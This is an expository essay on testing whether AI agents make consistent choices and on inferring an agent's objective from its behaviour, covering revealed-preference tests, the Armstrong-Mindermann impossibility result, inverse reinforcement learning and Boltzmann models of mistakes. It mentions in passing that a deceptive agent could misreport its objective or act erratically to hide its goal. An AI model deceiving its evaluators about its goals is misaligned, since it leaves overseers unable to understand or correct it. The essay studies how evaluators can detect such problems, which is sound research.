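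The researchers then told the model how many points one unit cost instead of how many units one point would buy, which left the budgets unchanged. The average CCEI fell to about 0.9 in three versions of the task and to 0.698 in the version where the model divided money between itself and a stranger. When the model instead had to pick from 11 preset bundles, the averages were between 0.780 and 0.908. People also became less consistent, but their scores fell less than the model's.

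The objective that Chen and colleagues fitted to the model's original choices suggests a reason. It was close to √A + √B in all four versions, where A and B are the amounts of the two goods, whereas the objectives fitted to people's choices differed considerably between versions. An agent that maximises √A + √B divides its points in proportion to the two exchange rates. If a point buys 3 units of A or 1 unit of B, it spends 75 points on A and 25 on B. An agent could do the same, and earn a perfect score, by applying a rule of thumb to the numbers in the question without caring about meat or money. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues did not study the mechanism, but inverting the exchange rates is the kind of change that would disrupt such a rule.

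Andrews argues that a model should be marked down if its choices are inconsistent across different wordings of the same problem, and recommends putting several wordings into one batch. Language models are cheap to query and don't get bored, so evaluators can also test them on far more budgets than they could with people.

The most detailed results of 2026 come from Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated average return and risk, and answer "A" or "B" with a single token, the unit of text that a model produces in one step. A model gives every possible token a score, which determines how likely the model is to produce it. For seven models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the scores for "A" and "B" directly to measure how strongly each model favoured one portfolio.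 For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly asked the same question many times. None of the twelve is among the strongest models of late 2026, and none reasoned before answering.

All twelve models always preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Their preferences were also largely transitive. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it preferred the first to the third in 86–100% of cases, compared with 50% for an agent choosing by coin flip.

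The models did worse when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. The addition should not have changed the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other, and an index of 1 would mean that it didn't. The average index ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a change in the odds of about 17%, down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, which corresponds to a change by a factor of about 15. Odds can change without reversing a choice, and Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' ranking of the portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not.

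Position also affected the choices, and most models strongly favoured one label even when A and B were the same portfolio. Among the seven models with public weights, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was plainly better, but it decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk and 42% of those between portfolios of about equal value. The transitivity figures are averaged over both orders, so a user who shows the options in only one order may get less consistent choices. Asking four of the models to explain their reasoning first didn't remove the bias, and in three of them the estimated bias became several times larger.

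Little evidence supports Buchanan and Foster's suspicion that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to the extra option have a common cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the worst possible score for position but one of the better scores for ignoring the extra option, while Gemma 2 9B did well on position and badly on the extra option.

### Consistency under an assigned role

Evaluators often assign a model a role, and the effect on consistency depends on the role. GPT-3.5 was equally consistent when Chen and colleagues told it to act as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave models professional roles, such as biotechnology expert or economist, and found more GARP violations and a lower CCEI than without them. The economist role was among the less consistent.

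A role can also change what the model is trying to do. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 played simulated slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The poor character's sessions were 34 times as long as the rich character's, and the model labelled its strategy as risk-seeking in 85% of the poor character's rounds. Some difference is unsurprising, because the instructions told the rich character to preserve wealth and the poor one to take calculated risks.

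The pooled choices of those two characters would probably fail a consistency test even if each character was perfectly consistent. Andrews therefore recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that batch. That is sensible for testing whether the model can hold an objective. An owner whose agent will change roles also needs to know how much the agent's choices change with its role.

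### What a pass proves

If an agent passes a powerful test, some objective fits its choices. The evaluator still doesn't know whether that objective is the intended one, or even which objective it is, since many can fit the same purchases. Andrews notes that a perfectly coherent agent may have a terrible objective.

An agent can choose consistently and still have the wrong objective, as Buchanan and Foster's last experiment shows, although they ran it for another purpose. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on portfolio choices, one to be almost indifferent to risk and the other to avoid it. On portfolios outside the training data, both copies showed the intended attitude almost exactly. Both also scored well on transitivity, at 100% and 96%. An investor who wanted one copy and received the other would lose out, and could not detect the mix-up from any consistency score.

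It is also unclear how consistent larger models are. Andrews cites Mazeika and colleagues, who found in 2025 that larger models' choices largely fit a single utility function but sometimes served unappealing goals. Andrews also cites Ajayi and colleagues, who found substantial inconsistency in stress tests in 2026.

Passing GARP is also weak evidence because GARP covers preferences but not beliefs. Suppose an agent can buy P tickets, which pay $3 if some code passes its tests, and F tickets, which pay $3 if it fails. When both cost $1, the agent spends $20 on 8 P tickets and 12 F tickets. Later, when P tickets cost $2 and F tickets still cost $1, it spends $32 on 11 P tickets and 10 F tickets. These purchases satisfy GARP because the later bundle would have cost $21 the first time, when the agent had only $20.

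But suppose that an extra dollar is never worth more to the agent than the one before. Then buying more F tickets than P tickets when both cost the same makes sense only if the agent thinks the code is at least as likely to fail as to pass. Buying more P tickets than F tickets when P tickets cost twice as much makes sense only if it thinks passing is at least twice as likely as failing. No single belief meets both conditions, so the purchases are consistent only if the agent received new evidence between them.

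The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito worked out the general version of this test in 2015. It checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money can explain all of an agent's bets. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of nobody who had applied it to a language model. An agent that prefers known risks to unknown ones can fail this stricter test, even though many people would want an agent to have that preference when it is unsure of the odds.

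### Inconsistent choices that are not errors

Sensible choices can depend on which other options are available, as the economist Amartya Sen showed with several examples. A guest who sees one apple left in a bowl may politely leave it, but would take an apple if there were two. If only the fruit matters, this is inconsistent, because the guest turns down an apple in one case and takes one in the other. In another example, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is as good as before, but the guest has learned something about the host from the added option.

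An AI agent could behave the same way. It might accept a programming job, but if the client also offers double pay for skipping the security checks, it might decline both versions because the second offer makes it doubt the client. An evaluator who records only that the agent accepted the ordinary job once and refused it once will see a contradiction.

The contradiction disappears if the evaluator describes the outcomes more fully, as "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one". But like a penalty for thinking chosen after the fact, a new description could make any set of choices look consistent, so the evaluator needs separate evidence that the agent responds to the feature it adds. If the new description is right, the guest should take the last apple after hearing that there are more in the kitchen, and the agent should accept the ordinary job after hearing that the evaluator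 added the other option at random. The choices of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested are harder to explain this way, because an inferior portfolio reveals very little about the other two.

Choices can also change because the chooser's state has changed. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call the diner irrational. Such changes are easier to miss in animals. Researchers can't explain the options to them, so the animals have to learn by trying each one, and eating while they learn makes them less hungry.

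Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested whether this could explain reports that animals, like people, change their preferences when an inferior option appears. Starlings chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. The birds also trained with one of two decoys, each of which gave less food for the wait than either main option. One decoy gave more food per session than the other, so the birds that trained with it were better fed.

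The researchers first left out the decoys and gave the birds as much extra food as each decoy would have provided. The birds preferred the larger meal more strongly when they had eaten less, so hunger alone could shift the preference.

Next, two groups of six birds trained with the decoys. In one group, the decoys affected how much the birds ate, and their choices looked irrational in the expected direction. For instance, they chose the smaller meal more often when the richer decoy was on offer than when there was no decoy and they had trained with the poorer one. In the other group, the researchers gave the birds extra food to make up the difference between the decoys, and found no significant violations of rationality.

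The groups were small, and some of the effects in the first group were only just significant or just missed significance. Six birds are also too few to rule out a modest effect of the decoys. The better evidence is a comparison within the first group, where preferences did not change significantly when the researchers added or removed a decoy without changing how well fed the birds were. If the birds had been judging each meal against the decoy, their preferences should have changed then too.

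Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that hunger may also explain an earlier result with grey jays. Jays from two training conditions differed in their willingness to reach further into a tube for three raisins, which looked like a bias in how they compared options. But one group had already collected about 62 raisins and the other about 25, so the second group had more reason to risk reaching further. Nobody had tested this explanation for the jays, and Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animals' choices.

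An AI agent's equivalent of hunger is what it carries over from earlier work, such as its remaining money, the results it has seen and the unfinished tasks in its records. Buchanan and Foster removed this influence by asking every question in a separate session. But an agent at work has a history, and the one that bought test runs on Monday may have had finished code to test that day and new code to write on Tuesday. To check whether this explains its choices, the evaluator can return to a single point in the project, make two copies of the agent, and show one Monday's prices and the other Tuesday's. If each copy still buys more of whatever is more expensive, a change in the state of the project can't explain the choices.

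## What observed choices cannot settle

Suppose a delivery robot turns left at every junction. Its choices pass any consistency test, but they don't show what it is trying to achieve. The turns come from both an objective and a decision rule, neither of which the evaluator sees, and at least four combinations of the two would produce the same turns.

| Decision rule | Objective | Where a perfect maximiser of that objective would turn |
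|---|---|---|
| Pick the higher score | 1 point for left, 0 for right | Left |
| Pick the lower score | −1 point for left, 0 for right | Right |
| Turn left whatever the scores | 0 for both | Either way |
| Pick the higher score, using a map with left and right swapped | 1 point for reaching the charger, which is on the right | Right |

On the first reading, the robot has made no errors. On the second and fourth, every turn was a mistake. On the third, no turn could be a mistake, because no option is better than any other.

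In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove that this problem is general. They assume the observer already knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every possible situation, so more observation would not help. A decision rule, which they call a planner, turns an objective into a policy and includes the agent's false beliefs and all its other failings. They prove that for any policy and any objective, some decision rule produces that policy from that objective. The proof takes one line, because a rule can ignore the objective and always return the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any objective.

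This matters to anyone who acts on a guess about the objective. Suppose an assistant must steer for the robot, and one direction is worth 1 point and the other −1, but the assistant doesn't know which is which. If it picks the wrong one, the shortfall is 2 points, the largest possible. Tossing a coin limits the average shortfall to 1, and no method guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which every policy the assistant could follow has a shortfall of at least half the largest possible under some objective.

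Researchers who estimate objectives get around the theorem by assuming a decision rule. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey a field in economics and one in machine learning that do this. Both fields assume that people maximise something and must explain why people in the same observed situation choose differently. They use the same formula for the probability of each choice but interpret it differently. In economics, people always pick their best option, for reasons the observer can only partly see. In machine learning, the objective itself rewards varying one's choices. Other researchers interpret the formula as describing mistakes. An agent that accepts a job seven times in ten could fit all three accounts, but its refusals would be errors only under the third.

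### Choosing the simplest explanation

A robot that minimises its own objective seems contrived, and scientists usually prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit equally well (Occam's razor). To see whether this preference would help, Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a rule and objective by the length, K, of the shortest computer program that writes out both.

A program that writes out a rule and an objective needs only one more instruction to apply one to the other and produce the policy. So no pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the policy itself:

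K(any pair that fits) ≥ K(policy) − a small constant.

But anyone who has the policy can build a contrived pair from it with a few extra symbols. One such pair has an objective of zero and a rule that follows the policy regardless. Another has an objective that gives a point for doing whatever the policy does, and a rule that collects the points. A third reverses both signs in the second pair. For all three,

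K(contrived pair) ≤ K(policy) + a small constant.

These pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. Reversing both signs in the true pair also leaves its predictions unchanged. If the robot wants to reach the charger and has a bad map, an objective that penalises reaching the charger, combined with a rule that seeks the lowest score, predicts the same turns and is barely longer to write down. An assistant that adopted this objective would keep the robot away from the charger permanently.

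The lengths depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language that gives the true pair a one-letter name. The result therefore holds only for languages in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. Counting running time as well as length doesn't remove the problem, because a rule that ignores its objective runs as fast as the policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against the true pair. They point to an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The policy contains only the prices, while the true pair must also specify how much of each price reflects a liking for the item and how much reflects the digits.

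More information doesn't necessarily need a longer program, though. The shortest way to write down everything a person would do may be to describe what the person wants and how they think, and then run that description. The degenerate pairs would then contain the true pair and be slightly longer than it. But the true pair would be shorter by only a few symbols, and a change of programming language could reverse that. Further observation could not widen the gap, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour. It is therefore fairly safe to say that simplicity can't be trusted to find the true pair, but whether it favours the wrong ones remains open.

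Someone who only wants to predict the robot can use any of the pairs, but an evaluator deciding whether to correct it needs the right one. The argument may seem to prove too much, since it also applies to physics. A physicist could put the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions, leaving no role for the laws of nature, and could still forecast what will actually happen. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a related distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett attributes beliefs and goals to things in order to predict them, whereas we attribute preferences to people to find out what they want, so that someone can satisfy it.

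### Watching the agent in more places

An evaluator who knows the decision rule can learn a lot from a new situation. Suppose the robot is known to pick the option with the higher score and to have a correct map. The evaluator can then move the charger from the left to the right and see whether the robot values turning left or charging. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites earlier work showing that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity in this way.

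Within a single environment, some ambiguity remains even when the rule is known. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that no amount of data can distinguish an objective from a "shaped" version of it. Shaping assigns an arbitrary number to each state of the world. At each step, it adds the next state's number, discounted for the delay, and subtracts the current state's number.

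For example, suppose a robot gives each step 90% of the weight of the step before, and we assign the number 10 to one room and 0 to everywhere else. Entering the room then earns an extra 9 points, each further step inside costs 1, and leaving costs 10. If the robot leaves on the next step, the weighted extras add up to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. They also cancel out if it stays longer, so the robot behaves the same with or without them.

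This is harmless until the evaluator applies the estimated objective elsewhere. Suppose a more patient robot gives each step 95% of the weight of the one before. The same extras would then make staying in the room permanently 10 points worse than never entering it. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard decision rules, an objective estimated at one discount rate may lead to the wrong behaviour at another, however close the two rates are. They prove the same for small changes in how the environment responds to actions.

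When the decision rule is unknown, observing the robot in more environments doesn't narrow down its objective, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the robot would do in every environment. If the charger moves and the robot follows it, the robot may be maximising an objective that rewards charging or minimising one that penalises it. Every later observation will fit both explanations equally well.

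Asking the agent what its objective is doesn't avoid the problem either, because its answer is one more piece of behaviour. An honest agent and a deceptive one might give the same answer, so an evaluator who believes it is assuming that the agent reports its objective accurately.

### Assumptions that fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient a normative assumption. This is a belief about which objectives are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that nobody can derive from observed behaviour alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is never establish what ought to be. People often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions.

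Irrational choices can still reveal what an agent wants, but the observer has to know what kind of mistakes the agent makes. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a hole, with rewards in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so the choice reveals nothing about the preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the preferred reward, so an observer who knows that the person is an optimist learns more from this mistake than from the rational choice.

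*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an agent's decision rule can be learned from data with only mild assumptions. It used simulated agents that moved around small grids with rewards in some squares. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or easily tempted by nearby rewards. A neural network had to infer both the decision rule and the rewards. Its score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards.

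The method assumed that each agent used the same decision rule on all the grids. That assumption doesn't exclude the reversed pair, so Shah and colleagues also assumed that the agent was close to optimal, which they built in by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner. The average score was 86.4% with this initial training and 2.6% without it, even though the network without it predicted the agents' moves better. On new grids, that network predicted 72.4% of the moves of the agent that planned perfectly, while the version that had inferred the rewards well predicted 63.6%. An evaluator therefore can't treat accurate prediction as evidence that it has found the objective.

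Shah and colleagues also gave the network 7,000 examples with known rewards, so that it could learn the decision rule before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. The average score was 89.5%. This is encouraging, but the researchers had written the agents' objectives themselves. An evaluator can tell a real AI agent to maximise points, but part of the evaluator's task is to find out whether it does.

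Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replaced the assumption of near-perfect choice with a stated limit on how far each agent falls short of the best choice. Suppose the robot's scores for left and right can't be negative and must add up to 1. If the evaluator says turning left is at most 0.2 worse than the best option, the score for left must be at least 0.4. A limit of zero raises this minimum to 0.5, and a limit of 1 excludes nothing. When several agents share an objective, each agent's limit can rule out more candidates. Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied agents can narrow the set to the right objectives even if none of them is close to optimal.

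This makes the assumption explicit, which is an improvement, but someone still has to choose the limit. If it is too strict, it excludes the true objective. A score of 0.5 for each direction satisfies every limit, so the method can't by itself exclude an objective that gives the robot no preference about where it goes. Kim and colleagues need further rules to avoid selecting such an objective.

Another source of information is the agent's inner workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She might want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. The two objectives are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an evaluator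 might settle the question by checking whether the program estimated its chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when that chance was high or low. The evaluator would still have to assume that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance. This is harder to establish in a neural network, whose parts have no names.

Which assumptions are reasonable for an AI agent depends largely on what its makers know about its training. If training repeatedly strengthened whatever raised its score on programming jobs, it is reasonable to assume that the agent is competent at similar jobs and isn't seeking the worst outcome. Assuming that its objective is the training score is a much stronger claim, and usually assumes what we are trying to find out. Assuming that the agent uses the same decision rule on unfamiliar tasks is also risky. Shah and colleagues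 call this a strong assumption even for people, who may have different biases in different areas. Assuming the wrong decision rule can badly distort the estimated objective. Experiments that change the stakes or the evidence can provide some of the missing information, but they also rely on assumptions, such as that the objective stays the same throughout.

### Verdicts that need fewer assumptions

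Some choices are poor under a very wide range of objectives. Suppose a programming agent doesn't know whether a client runs the old or the new version of some software. It has four ways to do the job.

| Code | Pay if the client has the old version | Pay if the client has the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the old version | $10 | $0 |
| Written for the new version | $0 | $10 |
| Works with both | $4 | $4 |
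| Works with both, delivered late | $3 | $3 |

Late delivery pays less than prompt delivery of the same code in either case, so prompt delivery dominates it in the decision-theoretic sense. Choosing late delivery is an error for any agent that wants only a higher payoff, whatever it believes about the client and however much it dislikes risk. This still relies on a normative assumption, because an agent that wanted to lose money would choose differently, but it is a much weaker assumption than assuming a complete objective.

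An option that pays more in every circumstance is sure to be the better choice only if choosing it doesn't affect which circumstance arises. Suppose an agent earns $4 if a server stays up and $1 if it crashes, and maintenance costs $1. Skipping maintenance pays $1 more whether or not the server crashes. But if maintenance cuts the chance of a crash from 90% to 10%, it raises the average payoff, net of its cost, from $1.30 to $2.70, so paying for it can be the better choice.

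The agent must also know about the better option, or be able to find it with little effort. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. An agent that sees late delivery first and stops looking may earn $3 without learning that it could have had $4.

Knowing an agent's objective isn't always enough to judge it, because its beliefs may still be unclear. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Its objective is the best average result, and it knows that the first treatment works for 60% of its current patients and the second for 40%. It then moves to patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit everything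 observed so far. In one, the first treatment would work for 80% of the new patients and the second for 20%. In the other, the first would work for 40% and the second for 80%. The AI could hold either model, so an observer can't tell which treatment it will consider better.

Bellot and colleagues rule out a decision when one particular alternative is better under every causal model that fits the observations. The table shows that a decision can also be ruled out when no single alternative always beats it. Prompt delivery of the code that works with both versions pays a certain $4. If p is the probability that the client has the old version, the first two options pay $10p and $10(1 − p) on average. At least one of these is always $5 or more, so no belief about the client's version makes the certain $4 the best choice for an agent that maximises its average payoff. Tossing a coin to choose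 between the first two options is also better than the certain $4, since it pays $5 on average whichever version the client has.

Whether taking the $4 is an error depends on the agent's objective. Suppose the objective is the square root of the agent's pay, so that each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The certain $4 is then worth √4 = 2, while either gamble at equal odds is worth ½ × √10, or about 1.58. The $4 is the best option as long as the agent puts the chance of the old version between about 37% and 63%. Tossing a coin to choose between the gambles doesn't help this agent, because the toss is also worth only about 1.58.

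Both agents prefer more money to less, so both would be wrong to choose late delivery for $3. To call the $4 choice an error, the evaluator must also know how quickly extra dollars lose value for the agent. If the objective is pay raised to some power, the certain $4 is the best choice at equal odds when that power is below about 0.76.

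## Fitting models that allow for mistakes

To forecast an agent's behaviour, and not only judge single choices, an evaluator has to estimate the agent's objective, which requires assuming a decision rule. The simplest rule is that the agent always picks its best option, but this rule handles inconsistent choices poorly. If an agent accepts a job on Monday and declines an identical one on Tuesday, the only objective that fits both choices is one that makes it indifferent between accepting and declining. Most methods therefore assume that the agent makes mistakes, and that it makes serious ones less often than minor ones.

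### The Boltzmann rule

The usual way to put this into numbers is the Boltzmann rule, whose formula comes from physics:

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the evaluator calculates exp(β × value) for every available option and divides each result by the total. The number β, which can't be negative, measures how closely the agent's choices follow its values. At a β of 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it picks its best option more and more reliably. With two options, only the gap between their values matters:

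probability of choosing the better option = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × gap))

If an agent values dollars and has a β of 5 per dollar, it accepts the programming job worth $0.20 about 73% of the time, because β × gap is 1. It accepts a job worth $1 over 99% of the time. Refusing the $0.20 job would be an ordinary mistake, but refusing the $1 job would be good evidence that β is lower than the evaluator thought, or that the agent wants something other than dollars.

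Researchers now apply the rule to language models. The method in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates how much an agent values each situation it could move to by finding the values that make its actual moves most probable. Researchers can use the rule without assuming that the agent computes values and then chooses partly at random. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that flawed reasoning could produce the same pattern of choices.

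The choices reveal only the product of β and the gap. An agent that picks the better option 73% of the time could have a gap of 1 and a β of 1, or a gap of 2 and a β of 0.5. Observing the same choice more times can't distinguish a weak preference pursued carefully from a strong one pursued carelessly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an evaluator who assumes the wrong β gets every value multiplied by the same factor.

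The strengths of preferences can still be compared within one agent. If the agent picks the better option 73% of the time in one pair and 88% in another, the difference in value between the options is twice as large in the second pair, provided β is the same for both. This comparison depends on the agent's mistakes, because an agent that never made any would pick the better option every time in both pairs, and we couldn't tell which preference was stronger.

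To get a single answer, researchers fix the scale by convention. Abels and colleagues make the sizes of an agent's main preference weights add up to 1, while Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fixes the ends of the utility scale. The estimate of β depends on that convention, so a higher β in one study than in another doesn't show that the first agent was more careful. An evaluator who wants to measure the gap between two options in dollars could add money to the option the agent picks less often until it picks each half the time. If the agent values dollars, the amount added is the gap.

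### When the assumed rule is wrong

No real agent follows the formula exactly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an agent's true decision rule can depart from the assumed one before the estimated objective goes wrong. (Inverse reinforcement learning means estimating an objective from behaviour.) They assumed the evaluator had unlimited data and used two standards of success. The looser standard requires only that the estimated objective identify the best behaviour in the environment where the evaluator watched the agent, while the stricter one requires it to rank all possible behaviours correctly.

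| Assumed decision rule | When the best behaviour still comes out right | When the whole ranking still comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | Never, if the assumption is wrong at all | Never, and usually not even if the assumption is true |
| Boltzmann | If the agent's likeliest action is always the best one | If β is the only thing the evaluator got wrong |
| Optimal, with a bonus for varying its actions | In some cases, with no simple description | If the size of the bonus is the only thing the evaluator got wrong |

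The result in the first row follows from the evaluator's assumption that the agent behaves optimally. The evaluator takes whatever the agent does to be best for it, so if the agent uses any other decision rule, the evaluator will misjudge some objectives.

The Boltzmann rule tolerates mistakes better, because only the agent's most likely action has to be right. For example, an agent might have three options worth 2, 1 and 0 to it, and pick the best one 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A Boltzmann fit identifies the best option but rates the other two as equal. If the best option then disappears, the evaluator can't tell which of the other two the agent prefers. A systematic mistake does more harm than scattered ones, because an option that the agent wrongly picks most of the time will look like its favourite.

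None of the three rules allows for a wrong discount rate, which is the weight an agent gives to each step relative to the step before. Suppose an agent can submit a quick fix, worth 6 points to it immediately, or start a full repair, worth nothing at the first step and 10 points at the second. The agent gives the second step half the weight of the first, so the repair is worth 5 points at the start. With a β of 1, the agent picks the quick fix 73% of the time.

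The evaluator knows β and the value of the quick fix, but assumes that the agent gives the second step 90% of the weight of the first. To explain the 73%, the repair must still be worth 5 points at the outset, so the evaluator calculates that a finished repair is worth 5 ÷ 0.9, or about 5.6 points. This is less than the quick fix is worth, so the evaluator concludes that the agent doesn't much care for thorough work. If both jobs took one step, the evaluator would expect the agent to pick the quick fix 61% of the time. The agent would actually pick the repair 98% of the time, because its only reason for preferring the quick fix was impatience.

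A wrong model of the environment causes the same kind of problem. Suppose the agent accepts the original $1 contract half the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, this means it values accepting and declining equally. An evaluator who thinks the agent's chance of success is 60% solves 0.60 − 0.40λ = 0 and concludes that λ = 1.5, so the agent gives a lost dollar 1.5 times the weight of a gained one. But if the agent acts on a 50% chance, it weighs lost and gained dollars equally, and the evaluator has mistaken a different estimate of the odds for a dislike of losses.

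Helzner found this trade-off between beliefs and utilities in simulated data. An agent's choices under uncertainty could be used to estimate quite precisely how closely it followed its own expected utilities, but they provided very little information about its underlying beliefs and utilities. Adding gambles with stated probabilities would separate beliefs from utilities given unlimited data, but with realistic amounts it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1%.

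*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a small error in the discount rate can badly distort the estimated objective. The paper measures the distance between two objectives on a scale from 0, when they rank behaviours the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. Most pairs of objectives are about 0.5 apart. For the standard rules, an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the model of the environment can put the estimated objective about 0.5 from the true one, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

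This happens because large gains and losses can almost cancel. Suppose a project loses 1,000 points now and returns 1,120 at the next step. An agent that gives the next step 90% of the weight of this one values the project at 8 points, while an agent that gives it 89% values the project at about −3. The proof uses this effect through shaping, which adjusts an objective in ways that cancel out at one discount rate but not at others. If the adjustments are large enough, the remainder at other rates outweighs everything else in the objective.

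These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single contrived pair of objectives is enough to break their guarantee. Knowing that the true objective is simple might rule such pairs out. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) also constructs small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but it proves that under certain assumptions the error in the objective grows only in proportion to the error in the decision rule. Skalse and Abate object that the proof requires a single best-fitting objective, which rarely exists, and often also requires a mathematical condition that nobody has shown to be typical.

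Nobody knows how often a slightly wrong rule ruins an estimate in practice, but it can happen. *Human irrationality* reports that wrongly assuming rationality can leave an observer worse off than ignoring the behaviour and keeping their initial guess. An evaluator can at least repeat the analysis with several discount rates and success probabilities. If the estimated objective changes noticeably, the data are not enough to determine it.

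### Models with several kinds of mistake

Masters and Sardina let β depend on how erratic the agent looks. In their setting, an observer has a list of possible goals, knows the optimal route to each, and updates the probability of each goal as the agent moves. They show that an established formula with a fixed β can increase the observer's confidence in a goal when it should fall. In one example, an agent walks towards the first of three goals and then goes round in circles, which brings it no closer to any of them. With β set to 0.1, the formula gives the first goal a probability of 42% when the agent first reaches the circling point and 48% on its tenth visit.

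Their remedy starts with a rationality measure:

rationality = the highest value, across all candidate goals, of (cost of the cheapest route ÷ cost of the cheapest route that includes what the agent has already done)

An agent that follows a best route to any of the goals scores 1, and wasted effort lowers the score. The observer raises the score to a chosen power to get β, then sets each goal's probability proportional to exp(−β × extra cost).

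For example, a delivery robot might be heading for its charger or a shelf, each 10 steps from its starting point by the shortest route. After its wandering so far, reaching the charger will take at least 20 steps in total, and reaching the shelf at least 24. Its rationality is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, and squaring this gives a β of 0.25. The charger requires 4 fewer extra steps than the shelf, so its probability is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.25 × 4)), or 73%. With β fixed at 1, it would have been 98%. In the circling example, the new formula gives the first goal a probability of 98% at the start and 34% by the tenth visit, barely above the one-in-three chance of a random guess.

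This is a sensible way to avoid false confidence, though Masters and Sardina demonstrate it only on invented paths across a small grid. The score also doesn't show why an agent looks erratic. The agent could be confused, deceptive, facing difficulties the observer doesn't know about, or pursuing a goal that isn't on the list. Masters and Sardina suggest treating a low score as a reason to watch the agent more closely.

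Sometimes the mistake itself points to the goal. Someone who types "paer" probably wanted "pear". *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* describes a model with three places where an agent can go wrong:

- Its goal can change briefly into a similar one, such as a misspelling of the intended word.
- It plans only a limited number of steps ahead, using an imperfect search, and plans again when it runs out of steps.
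- It occasionally carries out a different action from the one it planned.

The observer works out how probable the agent's actions would be under each candidate goal and updates the probabilities of the goals accordingly. Two experiments compared the model's conclusions with those of people who watched the same agents and earned more for guessing the true goal.

In the first, 18 people watched an agent look for one of three gems in a maze with locked doors and single-use keys. In one sequence, the agent wanted the red gem but used its only key on the first of two doors, which put the gem out of reach. Both the people and the model inferred the goal as soon as the agent opened that door. The Boltzmann baseline, which assumes the agent has planned the whole route, shifted probability towards the yellow gem because the agent could still reach it.

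In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it spelled "paer", people and the model favoured "pear", but the Boltzmann baseline favoured "reap", which was fewer moves away.

Across all the sequences, the correlation between the model's conclusions and people's was 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second, higher than for any simpler version. But the Boltzmann baseline did slightly better than the model in the maze when the agent's only mistakes were stray steps. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, so the mistakes looked like random slips.

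These correlations measure agreement with human observers, not success at finding the true goal. The researchers also designed the sequences to contain the kinds of mistakes they had in mind. The results are good evidence that people distinguish several levels of error when they interpret an agent, but they don't show that the same three levels describe a language model's errors.

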